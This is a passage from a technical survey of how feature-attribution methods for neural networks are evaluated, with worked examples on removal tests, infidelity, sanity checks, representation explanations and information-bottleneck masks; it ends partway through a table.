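Zhang, Chen and colleagues applied these measures to nine attribution methods. One was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit. LRP had a lower bias than DeepSHAP, even though DeepSHAP, unlike LRP, is designed to approximate Shapley values. This suggests that the reference does not automatically favour methods designed to approximate Shapley values.

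Even so, the objectiveness measure has an answer key. The key comes from the model instead of annotators, but it depends on choosing the Shapley value as the definition of importance and the average pixel value as the replacement for a missing pixel. Robustness and commonness are weaker evidence, because an edge detector would produce stable maps whatever the model did, and several methods can share a fault. Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that methods can agree on explanations that do not reflect the truth about the network.

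### Removing features and watching the output

Removal tests are the most common way to check an attribution against a model. DeYoung and colleagues defined two of them for rationales, the sets of words that supposedly explain a prediction. With f as the probability of the predicted class and R as the rationale:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Without the words "superb" and "moving", the probability falls to 0.40, so the comprehensiveness of those two words is 0.50. With only those two words, the probability is 0.85, so their sufficiency is 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing its words lowers the probability a lot, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words lowers it little. Confusingly, a *low* sufficiency score means that the words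 are sufficient.

An attribution scores every word but doesn't select a rationale, so someone must decide how many words to include. DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words to avoid relying on one cut-off.

Petsiuk and colleagues do something similar for images, with many more steps. Their deletion test removes pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest and plots the probability of the class after each step. The score is the area under this curve, and a small area is good because it means the probability fell quickly. Their insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) treats deletion as a test of necessity and insertion as a test of sufficiency.

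For example, suppose a model outputs 0.6x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃, the input is (1, 1, 1), and setting a feature to zero removes it. An attribution that ranks the features correctly gives the deletion curve 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0, and with straight lines between the points, the area under it is 0.33. The reverse ranking gives 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0 and an area of 0.67. The two areas swap for insertion, so the correct ranking scores better on both tests.

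The two tests explore different parts of the function. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because it starts at the original image and at first stays close to it, while insertion starts at an arbitrary image, such as a black one. The paper also finds that deletion gives better scores to sharp maps, while insertion gives better scores to more diffuse ones, such as those from RISE.

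### When one feature is enough

Necessity and sufficiency can come apart completely. Take f = max(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 1), again with zero for absence. The output is 1. Consider the explanation {x₁}, which names only the first feature:

- Keeping only x₁ gives max(1, 0) = 1. Nothing is lost, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible score.
- Removing x₁ gives max(0, 1) = 1. Nothing changes, so comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst score that any explanation of this output can receive.

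If the model is min(x₁, x₂) instead, the results reverse. Keeping only x₁ loses the whole output, and so does removing only x₁. The same explanation therefore has the worst sufficiency and the best comprehensiveness.

Both scores are correct, because in the max model x₁ is sufficient for the output but not necessary. Shanklin and colleagues observe that a rationale alone does not show whether its features are meant to be sufficient or necessary, so a user must decide before choosing a test. The explanation {x₁, x₂} scores perfectly on both tests in both models, but it explains little because it names every feature.

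The same models show that a deletion score depends on the model as well as the attribution. For max, deleting either feature first gives the curve 1, 1, 0 and an area of 0.75, so even a perfect attribution looks poor. For min, every order gives an area of 0.25. Deletion scores are therefore useful for comparing attributions of the same output, but not for judging an attribution by itself.

Querying the model is also not straightforward, because removing features can create inputs unlike any in the training data. For example, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised the comprehensiveness of gradient explanations from 0.15 to 0.61 on reports of clinical trials by changing how a model responded to texts with missing words. The model's F1 score on the task stayed at 58.3.

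### Infidelity

Removal tests mostly check how an attribution ranks the features. Infidelity also checks the size of the scores. It treats the attribution φ as a prediction of how the output will change when the input changes, and averages the squared error of that prediction:

infidelity = E[ ( φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

I is a random change subtracted from the input, and E is the average over such changes. The product φ·I multiplies each feature's score by its change and adds the results, which gives the drop in output that the attribution predicts. The actual drop is f(x) − f(x − I). A low value means the attribution predicts the drop well.

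The formula uses a score per unit of change, such as a gradient, whereas Integrated Gradients and SHAP give each feature's total contribution. When I represents removing features, setting its entries to 1 for removed features and 0 for the rest makes the two kinds of score comparable.

With this convention, the product model f = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) shows how the result depends on which changes are tested. Removing either feature or both lowers the output by 6. If the test removes only one feature at a time, the scores (6, 6) predict every drop perfectly and have an infidelity of 0, while the SHAP scores (3, 3) have an infidelity of 9. Now suppose the test also removes both features together, and all three removals are equally likely. The scores (6, 6) predict a drop of 12 for the joint removal, so their infidelity is (0 + 0 + 36)/3 = 12. The SHAP scores predict the joint drop correctly, and their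 infidelity is (9 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6. The best possible attribution is (4, 4), which still has an infidelity of 4 because the features interact and no pair of scores can predict all three drops exactly.

Kowsar and colleagues use random noise instead of removals. For small noise, the best attribution for the product model is the gradient, (3, 2), because the model is nearly linear close to the input. Measuring infidelity therefore requires no labels, but someone has to decide which changes to the input are of interest.

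### Mathematical properties in place of data

Some researchers avoid test data by stating properties, called axioms, that any reasonable attribution should have, and proving which methods have them. Sarpong and Commey note that such a proof is about the method itself, so it holds for every dataset.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. This matters to anyone who wants to state what share of that difference a feature contributed. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet this requirement, but gradient times input does not, as the product model showed.

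The sensitivity axiom requires a feature that changes the prediction to receive a nonzero score. It rules out methods that overlook a feature because increasing it further no longer changes the output. The plain gradient is one such method, because it is zero wherever the output has levelled off.

Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions, however their internal parts differ. Guided Backpropagation violates it, because it sets negative gradients to zero on their way back through each ReLU unit. Compare two small networks:

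A(x) = ReLU(x)  and  B(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x)

Networks A and B both output x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. At x = 1, the ordinary gradient is 1 for A and 2 − 1 = 1 for B. Guided Backpropagation discards the −1, so it gives 1 for A and 2 for B. These scores differ only because the two networks implement the same function differently.

These axioms still allow many answers. In the max model at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the scores (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4) all add up to 1. Symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable features receive equal scores, leaves only (0.5, 0.5). But the baseline is still a free choice, and no axiom guarantees that users can draw the conclusions they want from the scores.

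### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Users often want to know what would happen if a feature changed. A loan applicant may wonder whether a higher credit score would help, or a hospital whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) mention a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. They prove that such conclusions can be unreliable.

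In their set-up, the user sees only the attribution and must decide between two ways in which the model might respond to a feature near its current value. For example, the output might rise or fall as the feature increases. The theorem applies under three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature receives the score that it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both properties.
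- The baseline gives some weight to values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question. A black image usually does, and so does a set of training examples in which the feature varies.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size qualify, but linear models do not.

Let P₁ be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and P₂ the lowest over all models with the second. The theorem states that:

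P₁ + P₂ ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves a half for each, so no way of interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

An example with a single feature z shows why. If the input is z = 1 and the baseline is z = 0, a complete method must give z the score f(1) − f(0), however f behaves between those two points.

| Model | For z up to 0.5 | For z above 0.5 | Direction near z = 1 | Score |
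|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | z | z | Rising | 1 |
| B | 3z | 2 − z | Falling | 1 |
| C | 1 − z | z | Rising | 0 |

Models A and B receive the same score although they respond to z in opposite ways. Models A and C are identical for every z from 0.5 upwards but receive different scores. C's score is zero even though its output depends on z, so a score of zero does not mean that a feature is irrelevant. The argument extends to models with many features because, by linearity, other features do not affect the score of a feature that acts alone. For any behaviour near the input, one can obtain any score by changing the function between that neighbourhood and the baseline.

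The theorem's axioms are compatible, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both. Labels would not help, because A and B would still receive the same score even if the user knew the correct class.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond the theorem's worst case, since training may rarely produce such awkward functions. They prove that even for a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear attribution can disagree with the slope at least a quarter of the time. In experiments, they trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output, so their ground truth came from the model and needed no annotation.

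SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image results are less damaging than they appear, because the test concerned individual pixels and people usually read a heat map by region. The tabular results are more troubling, since users do ask about single features such as income.

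The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the question precisely and then put it to the model directly. To learn whether a feature matters within a distance δ, one can try n random values in that range and see whether the output ever changes by more than ε. If the model's output cannot change faster than L times the change in the input, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a feature that matters with probability:

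1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would give a probability above 90%.

Several uses of attribution remain valid despite the theorem. For linear models, all the tested methods recover the model's response to a change. The plain gradient reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change to a feature matters. The theorem does not cover LIME, RISE and other methods that are not both complete and linear, though this does not guarantee that they are reliable. A SHAP or Integrated Gradients score is still a valid way to divide up the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, but it is a mistake to treat that division as a forecast of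 what changing a feature would do.

### Scrambling the model

An attribution that describes a model should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests based on this idea.

The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down to the input. After each step, it computes the attribution again and compares it with the original. The test needs a trained network and some images, but no labels.

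For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues train one network on the correct labels and another on the same images with the labels shuffled. The second network can only memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. If an attribution method gives similar maps for both networks, it cannot be explaining what the first network learned about the relation between images and labels. They compare this to a method that highlights the same parts of a CT scan even after someone has assigned the diagnoses at random.

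The label test requires a labelled training set, though no annotations. The shuffled network could in principle train on computer-generated labels, but the network it is compared with must train on real ones. Someone who has only the finished model can run the weight test but not the label test.

Adebayo and colleagues tested a large network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps hardly changed in the weight test, even when every weight was random. In the label test, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit for the network trained on shuffled labels. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge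 detector.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers scrambled many layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores changed almost at once, so the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero.

A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ at the input (5, 0) shows how this happens. Gradient times input gives (5w₁, 0). The second score is zero whatever the weights are, as is the score of every black background pixel around a white digit. This is correct when the baseline is zero, since those pixels already equal their baseline. Only the first score, 5w₁, depends on the model, and a picture of absolute scores hides its sign. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that later work found Integrated Gradients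 passes the weight test when the comparison keeps the signs.

### What the scrambling tests can establish

Binder and colleagues noticed that different methods did best on the weight test and on removal tests. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph one by one with blurred copies, and averaged the fall in the network's output over 1,000 photographs. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although they did worse on the weight test.

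They trace part of the disagreement to the way researchers compare maps. A common measure, structural similarity, contains the factor:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two identical maps give 1. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero, which the weight test counts as an excellent result. A method can therefore improve its score by being noisy, and gradients in deep networks are often noisy.

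Scrambling also changes the model less than one might expect. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, no change to the upper layers can make the network respond to it, and a faithful map should leave it blank before and after scrambling. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network, the new class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. Strong signals tend to survive even without skip connections. If one group of units is at least three times as active as another group of the same size, and the weights above them are random, the weaker group has at most about a 10% chance of contributing more to a positive output.

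Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a model's behaviour should change its explanation. They advise using the weight test only to detect whether scrambling has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question the choice of images in sanity checks. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a good method could give similar maps for both. They designed tasks in which the right answer differs from the most obvious object. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one. The plain gradient did the same, so both methods passed.

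Their evidence consists of example maps, which are weaker evidence than the measurements of Adebayo and colleagues. It is also in tension with Yang and Kim's finding that Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same map for a network that classified objects and one that classified scenes. But it still shows that a failure on one task does not prove that a method always ignores the model.

Passing the weight test proves even less. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should satisfy, but it is not a sufficient one. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and returned the noise as its attribution would pass easily, because every change to the weights would produce a completely different map. The test can show that a map depends on the model, but not that the map describes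 the model correctly. Yona and Greenfeld could call their espresso maps accurate only because they had built the task and knew which photograph mattered.

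## The case for explaining representations that have no classes

The methods and tests described so far mostly deal with an output that a person can name, such as the score for "cow". Many networks have no such output. An encoder trained without class labels turns each input into a representation, a list of perhaps 512 numbers, which other programs use to group similar inputs or to search for them. Crabbé and van der Schaar contrast such an encoder with a model that predicts a prostate cancer patient's risk of death with and without treatment. A doctor knows what both predictions mean, so can ask for an explanation of either one or of their difference. Nobody knows what the 37th number in a representation stands for, so there is little point in explaining it.

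### Turning a representation into one number

Crabbé and van der Schaar explain the inner product between the representation of the input and the representation of a varied input. If f is the encoder, x is the input and z is any variation of it, the target output is:

g(z) = f(x)·f(z) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · fⱼ(z)

The first factor, f(x), stays fixed while the attribution method varies z.

This target comes from a simple way of combining explanations. Let aᵢ(fⱼ) be the score of feature i when component j is the target. One can compute these scores for every component, weight them by the component's value and add them up, so that strongly active components count for more and inactive ones count for nothing:

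bᵢ = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · aᵢ(fⱼ)

With 512 components, this would mean running the method 512 times. But many methods are linear, which means that their scores for a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of their scores for each function. For these methods, the sum can move inside the brackets:

bᵢ = aᵢ(Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · fⱼ) = aᵢ(g)

A single run on g therefore gives the same answer. The signed gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP are all linear.

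The encoder f(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂) maps the input (1, 1) to the representation (2, 1). The target is the dot product of this fixed representation with f(z), which is 2(z₁ + z₂) + z₂ = 2z₁ + 3z₂. At z = (1, 1), Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the two input features scores of 2 and 3. Applying it to each component of the encoder separately gives (1, 1) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. The sum of these scores weighted by the representation, 2·(1, 1) + 1·(0, 1), is also (2, 3).

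The scores sum to 5, which is also the squared length of the representation, 2² + 1². Crabbé and van der Schaar prove this in general. If a method is linear and complete, then:

Σᵢ bᵢ = |f(x)|² − b₀

The proof takes one step, because a complete method's scores sum to g(x) minus a baseline term, and g(x) is f(x)·f(x). For Integrated Gradients, the baseline term b₀ is the value of g at the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), b₀ is 2 and the scores are 0 and 3.

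The inner product also avoids an arbitrary choice of axes. The axes of a representation have no meaning, so rotating all the representations together changes nothing of substance, and it leaves every inner product the same. Simpler targets depend on the axes. For the encoder above, averaging the gradients of the components gives (0.5, 1). A quarter turn changes the encoder to (−x₂, x₁ + x₂) and the average to (0.5, 0), so x₂ appears not to matter. The inner product gives (2, 3) both before and after the turn.

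Stretching an axis does change the scores. Doubling the second component changes them to 2 and 6, although a classifier trained on the representation could easily undo the stretch. So the method assumes that the lengths and angles in a representation are meaningful.

### What the tests found

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their scores on three encoders. One had learned to remove noise from handwritten digits and another to reproduce recordings of heartbeats. The third had learned, through a procedure called SimCLR, to give similar representations to altered copies of the same photograph. When they replaced the highest-scoring features with a baseline, the representation moved much further than when they replaced random features. Integrated Gradients produced the largest shift for all three encoders. In a remove-and-retrain test on the digits, deleting high-scoring pixels also raised the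 new network's error more than deleting random ones.

These tests need no annotations and, in principle, no class labels. However, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained the heartbeat encoder only on recordings labelled normal and used the average normal heartbeat as the baseline.

They also compared four encoders for handwritten digits. Three had learned without class labels, by copying images, removing noise or filling in missing pixels, and the fourth came from a classifier. The correlation between two encoders' attribution scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.39 among the first three, and from 0.32 to 0.44 between those and the classifier. Training on class labels therefore changed the attributions no more than switching from one unlabelled task to another. They did not compare encoders trained on the same task, so some of the disagreement may reflect chance differences between training runs.

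One objection is that adding up the components hides what each one does. This would matter most for disentangled autoencoders, which researchers train so that each component follows one property of an image, such as the position or size of a shape. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 of these networks on each of two image collections and drew a separate map for each component. The maps were hard to interpret. Stronger disentanglement made them slightly more distinct for digits (the rank correlation between disentanglement strength and map similarity was −0.15) but more alike for simple shapes (0.43). The position and size of a shape both depend on where its edges are, so two components can measure different properties from the same pixels. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that adding the maps together loses no interpretable information, at least for these networks.

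### Masking the input and watching the representation

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, reached a similar target by adapting RISE. They hide random parts of an image and measure how closely the new representation still points in the original direction:

scoreᵢ = (1/N) · Σₙ cos(f(x), f(x ⊙ mₙ)) · mₙ(i)

The formula does not depend on how the encoder works. Wickstrøm and colleagues also applied it to a hand-designed image descriptor that records edge directions and involves no training. On a photograph of a cat on a staircase, their map for this descriptor emphasised a cord running along the stairs, while the maps for two trained networks emphasised the cat.

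Unlike the inner product, cosine similarity ignores the length of a representation. In the example encoder, keeping only x₁ gives a representation of (1, 0), and keeping only x₂ gives (1, 1). Their inner products with (2, 1) are 2 and 3, but their cosine similarities are 0.89 and 0.95, so the two features look almost equally important.

Cosine similarity also causes problems for gradients. An input's similarity to itself is already at its maximum of 1, so the gradient there is zero for every feature. Even with two different images, rescaling a representation leaves the cosine unchanged, so the gradient-times-input scores of its components sum to zero. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fault in image networks with layers that rescale their own signals, where scores from earlier versions of LRP can shrink to zero. It adds rules that prevent this and reports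 that its method can also explain training objectives that use no class labels. Comparing maps with annotations might not expose the fault because, as the paper points out, a map whose scores sum to zero still has a highest point, which may well fall on the object.

Wickstrøm and colleagues use 3,000 masks per image. Their formula for the number of masks is N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²), where t is the error of each score and δ is the probability of exceeding it. With 3,000 masks, this keeps the error below about 0.03 with a probability of 99%, not below 0.01 as they state, which would require about 26,500 masks. The error they measured was much smaller than the formula's limit. They also record how much the similarity varies from mask to mask, and a second version, U-RELAX, sets the most uncertain pixels to zero.

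RELAX needs no labels to compute its scores, but its evaluation relied heavily on people:

- In the pointing game, Wickstrøm and colleagues merged the annotations of all the objects in an image, because a representation has no class to look for. On PASCAL VOC, RELAX scored 68.7% for a SimCLR encoder, compared with 59.9% for the averaged gradient. They did not compare it with always pointing at the centre, which did about as well in the class-by-class version of the game.
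- A faithfulness test checked whether the scores matched changes in a classifier's output. RELAX did better than the gradient methods, but the classifier was AlexNet, a separate network, so the test did not measure what the encoder itself relied on.
- Thirteen people each saw six maps for ten images and chose the one closest to how they would explain the important content. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes and U-RELAX received 29. This measures plausibility, and Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small.

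### Asking what an input resembles

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, argue that both of these methods address too narrow a question. For example, a user may want to know why a picture resembles dogs, not only what keeps it similar to itself. A feature may also score highly because it separates the picture from meaningless noise, when the user wants to know what separates it from cats.

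Their method, COCOA, therefore uses two sets of examples. The corpus C contains examples that the input might resemble, and the foil F contains examples to contrast them with. The target output is the difference between two average similarities:

γ(z) = (1/|C|) · Σ_{c in C} cos(f(z), f(c)) − (1/|F|) · Σ_{v in F} cos(f(z), f(v))

Any attribution method that can explain a class score can explain this number.

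Suppose the corpus for the example encoder is one input with the representation (1, 0) and the foil is one input with the representation (0, 1). At the input (1, 1), the target is (2 − 1)/√5, or 0.45. Setting x₁ to zero lowers it to 0, and setting x₂ to zero raises it to 1. So x₁ increases the input's resemblance to the corpus and x₂ reduces it, even though x₂ received the higher score when the input was compared with itself.

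Lin and colleagues tested COCOA on two encoders trained without class labels and on the internal representation of a classifier for X-rays of bones and joints. Each corpus held 100 training images of one class, and the foil was 1,500 random training images. Their insertion and deletion tests tracked the predicted probability of the corpus's class. The table gives the results for the X-rays, with RISE as the attribution method. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

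| Target output | Insertion, same class | Deletion, same class | Insertion, other class | Deletion, other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the image itself (RELAX) | 0.704 | 0.600 | 0.330 | 0.433 |
| Similarity to the corpus only | 0.701 | 0.617 | 0.497 | 0.269 |
| COCOA | 0.840 | 0.415 | 0.590 | 0.181 |
| Random scores | 0.624 | 0.629 | 0.406 | 0.407 |

"Same class" means that the X-ray belonged to the class in the corpus. For these X-rays, similarity to the corpus alone was barely better than random scores on deletion, so the foil was essential. When the classes differed, RELAX did worse than random scores. This hardly counts against RELAX, which identifies what keeps an abnormal X-ray similar to itself, because the test measured what makes it look normal. COCOA also did best in nearly all the other comparisons. One exception was Integrated Gradients on small photographs of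 the corpus's own class, where similarity to the image itself had an insertion score of 0.403 and COCOA had 0.386.

### Comparison examples as weak labels

Someone who collects a corpus of 100 dog pictures has in effect labelled them, even if the encoder never used class labels. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that COCOA "only requires a few class labels" after training. Even a single corpus image can work well, and sets of 20 or more gave similar results. The foil can be a random sample, which needs no labels. The corpus can also show a class the model never learned to predict, which is impossible with an ordinary class score. For models that compare images with text, a caption can replace the corpus images.

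A mistake in these labels changes what the attribution explains. Lin and colleagues prove that the target for a mixed corpus is a weighted average of the targets for its parts. If 20 of the 100 dog pictures actually show cats, the target is 80% resemblance to dogs and 20% resemblance to cats. An attribution could describe this target perfectly and still mislead a user who believes it concerns only dogs.

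Some comparisons produce attributions without class labels. Lin and colleagues used an original photograph as the corpus and altered copies of it as the inputs, to see which features survive the alteration. They also ran a classifier on the copies, and only this step needed class labels. For a photograph of an English springer, a breed of dog, the attribution maps highlighted the face in every copy that the classifier still recognised. When they rotated the photograph by 90 degrees, the classifier classified it as a llama and the map highlighted the dog's body instead.

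They also suggest that software could find suitable corpora automatically. This would save people from collecting examples, but someone would still have to recognise what the examples in each set had in common to make sense of the explanation.

Explaining a representation can require human choices even when there are no classes. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) studies encoders that represent places on the globe, and maps which parts of an image match a location. The mapping technique was originally for text and uses an empty string to estimate noise. Coordinates have no equivalent, because every pair is a real place. The study therefore uses the north pole as its "null" location, since the training data contain few or no images from there. This is more like choosing a baseline than a class label, but it still depends on a person's judgement about which location can serve as the null.

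### Whether anyone needs the whole vector explained

A correct explanation of the whole representation may still not answer any question a user has. Lin and colleagues tried explaining a photograph of a mountain under clouds by its similarity to itself. Both the mountain and the clouds got a mix of high and low scores, so it was impossible to tell which mattered more. When they asked what made the picture look like a mountain rather than clouds, or the reverse, they got a clear map each time.

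Search is the best case for explaining the whole vector. *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) applies RELAX to a system that finds liver CT scans similar to a given one. The system compares entire representations, so its developers have good reason to ask what the whole representation depends on. Explaining the similarity between the given scan and a returned scan would better answer a radiologist's narrower question of why the search returned that particular scan.

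Training examples can be easier to interpret than highlighted pixels. *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) traces a representation back to the training examples that most influenced it. A person can see what those examples share even if no classes were recorded. But the examples do not show which part of the input was responsible, and this kind of explanation may depend even more on the encoder's training. When Crabbé and van der Schaar ranked training examples by their closeness to the input's representation, the correlations between encoders were only 0.06 to 0.12.

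COCOA's more specific questions carry their own risk, because the formula produces a target and gives every pixel a score even if the encoder has learned nothing about the corpus. Lin and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation and recommend developing a separate check of whether the representation contains the relevant information.

### Class labels as a check on label-free scores

Recent work often goes back to using class labels. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) study encoders that learn to place images of the same class close together. To explain these encoders with Grad-CAM, they train an extra layer on class labels and use its class scores as the target. This is reasonable when labels already exist, but the resulting map explains the encoder and the added layer together.

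*MEDALLION* (Jung, He and colleagues, 2026) computes attribution scores without labels but uses labels to check them. It explains two-dimensional plots made by programs such as t-SNE, which places similar data points near one another. The method trains a neural network to reproduce each point's position, applies Integrated Gradients to the horizontal and vertical coordinates separately, and adds up the absolute scores. On handwritten digits, its scores agreed better than those of earlier methods with attributions from two classifiers trained with digit labels, both on average and for most digits.

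This is weak evidence of faithfulness. A plot might group digits by slant or thickness, which a classifier has reason to ignore. Crabbé and van der Schaar also found only moderate agreement between classifiers and encoders trained without labels. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that such plots generally have no ground-truth attributions, and that their network may reproduce the positions using different features from the original program.

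Adding absolute scores also makes the totals depend on arbitrary axes again. For the encoder (x₁ + x₂, x₂) at (1, 1), the totals are 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Rotating the plot by 45 degrees makes both totals 1.41 without changing any distances. The inner product would avoid this, but it depends on where the origin lies, which is just as arbitrary in a t-SNE plot.

Jung and colleagues' results on cells are more persuasive because they can be checked against established biology. In a plot of immune cells from a cancer study, natural killer cells did not form a distinct region, yet their highest-scoring genes included NKG7 and GNLY, two well-known markers of that cell type. The researchers needed no labels to score the genes in each cell. But they needed the cell types recorded in the original study to find the highest-scoring genes for natural killer cells, and biologists' knowledge of marker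 genes to recognise those genes as correct.

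## The case for using one modality to explain another

When a representation has no classes, someone must decide what an explanation of it should be about. For models that compare images with text, each input can be explained in terms of the other, because every image comes with a text. An explanation can show which parts of a photograph carry the information in its caption, and which words of the caption carry information about the photograph. Wang and colleagues based an attribution method on this idea, the multi-modal information bottleneck (M2IB). They present its independence from class labels as an advantage over standard methods for a single modality.

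M2IB adapts an earlier method for classifiers, and a comparison of the two shows exactly where the caption takes over from the label.

### A bottleneck inside a classifier

An information bottleneck is a rule for keeping the information in an input X that predicts a target Y while discarding the rest. The retained version of the input, Z, should maximise:

I(Z; Y) − β·I(Z; X)

The first term is higher when Z predicts the target better. The second is a penalty on all the information Z retains about the input, weighted by β. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show a bear, Y records whether a photograph shows one, and each photograph holds 1,000 bits. With β = 0.1, keeping the whole photograph scores 1 − 100 = −99, keeping only whether it shows a bear scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and keeping nothing scores 0.

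Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, applied this rule to classifiers that had already finished training. They leave the network's weights alone and add noise at one of its middle layers. If R is the activation of a feature at that layer, the later layers receive:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

The noise ε has the same mean and variance as the feature usually has, and the mask value λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the feature passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise passes. For each image, the method searches for the mask that minimises:

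−ln p(y | Z) + β · (information cost)

The first term is the cross-entropy, where y is the class and p is the probability the classifier assigns to that class. The information term is an upper limit on how much information Z contains about R.

The label enters the formula only as y. If y is "monkey", the mask lets through what the classifier needs to output "monkey", and a different y would produce a different mask. Schulz and colleagues aim to keep what is necessary for correct classification, but the formula works equally well if y is the class the classifier predicted.

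The search starts from a mask that passes almost everything (λ is about 0.993) and takes ten steps, each averaged over ten noisy copies of the image. The attribution for each place in the image is the total information the mask passes from the features there, measured in bits. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received almost none. A second version trains a small network to predict the mask for any image. It is faster once trained, but it must be trained on the whole training set.

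Because the information score is an upper limit, a score of zero guarantees that the classifier can reach its answer without that region. It does not guarantee that the classifier ignores the region. If a model's output is max(x₁, x₂) and both features equal 1, the mask can block x₁ and keep x₂, although the model treats the two alike. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard some evidence when an image shows several copies of an object.

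They tested the maps on 11,849 ImageNet photographs with small annotated boxes. For a box containing n pixels, they measured the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that fell inside it. Their method reached 0.620 on one network and 0.593 on another, while the best of the other methods reached 0.468 and 0.441. Its lead was smaller in removal tests, and Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better on one network (0.577 against 0.573). They had also used a removal test to choose their method's settings.

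### Putting the caption in the label's place

A photograph of a bear with the text "This is a picture of a bear" has no class label y. Wang and colleagues replace the label with E, the embedding that the model computes for the other half of the pair. The two objectives are:

I(Z_image; E_text) − β·I(Z_image; X_image)

I(Z_text; E_image) − β·I(Z_text; X_text)

The method fits one mask to the image while holding the text's embedding fixed, and another to the text while holding the image's embedding fixed. Both terms need approximations.

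The second term, the cost, is the easier one. If f is the activation of a hidden feature, the mask mixes it with noise:

Z = λf + σ(1 − λ)ε

Here ε is standard normal noise, with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets its scale. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between Z and a standard normal distribution. For one feature it is:

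cost = ½ · [ (λf)² + σ²(1 − λ)² − 1 − ln(σ²(1 − λ)²) ]

For a feature with an activation of 2 and a noise scale of 1, the cost rises quickly as the mask opens:

| Mask value λ | Mean of Z | Standard deviation of Z | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
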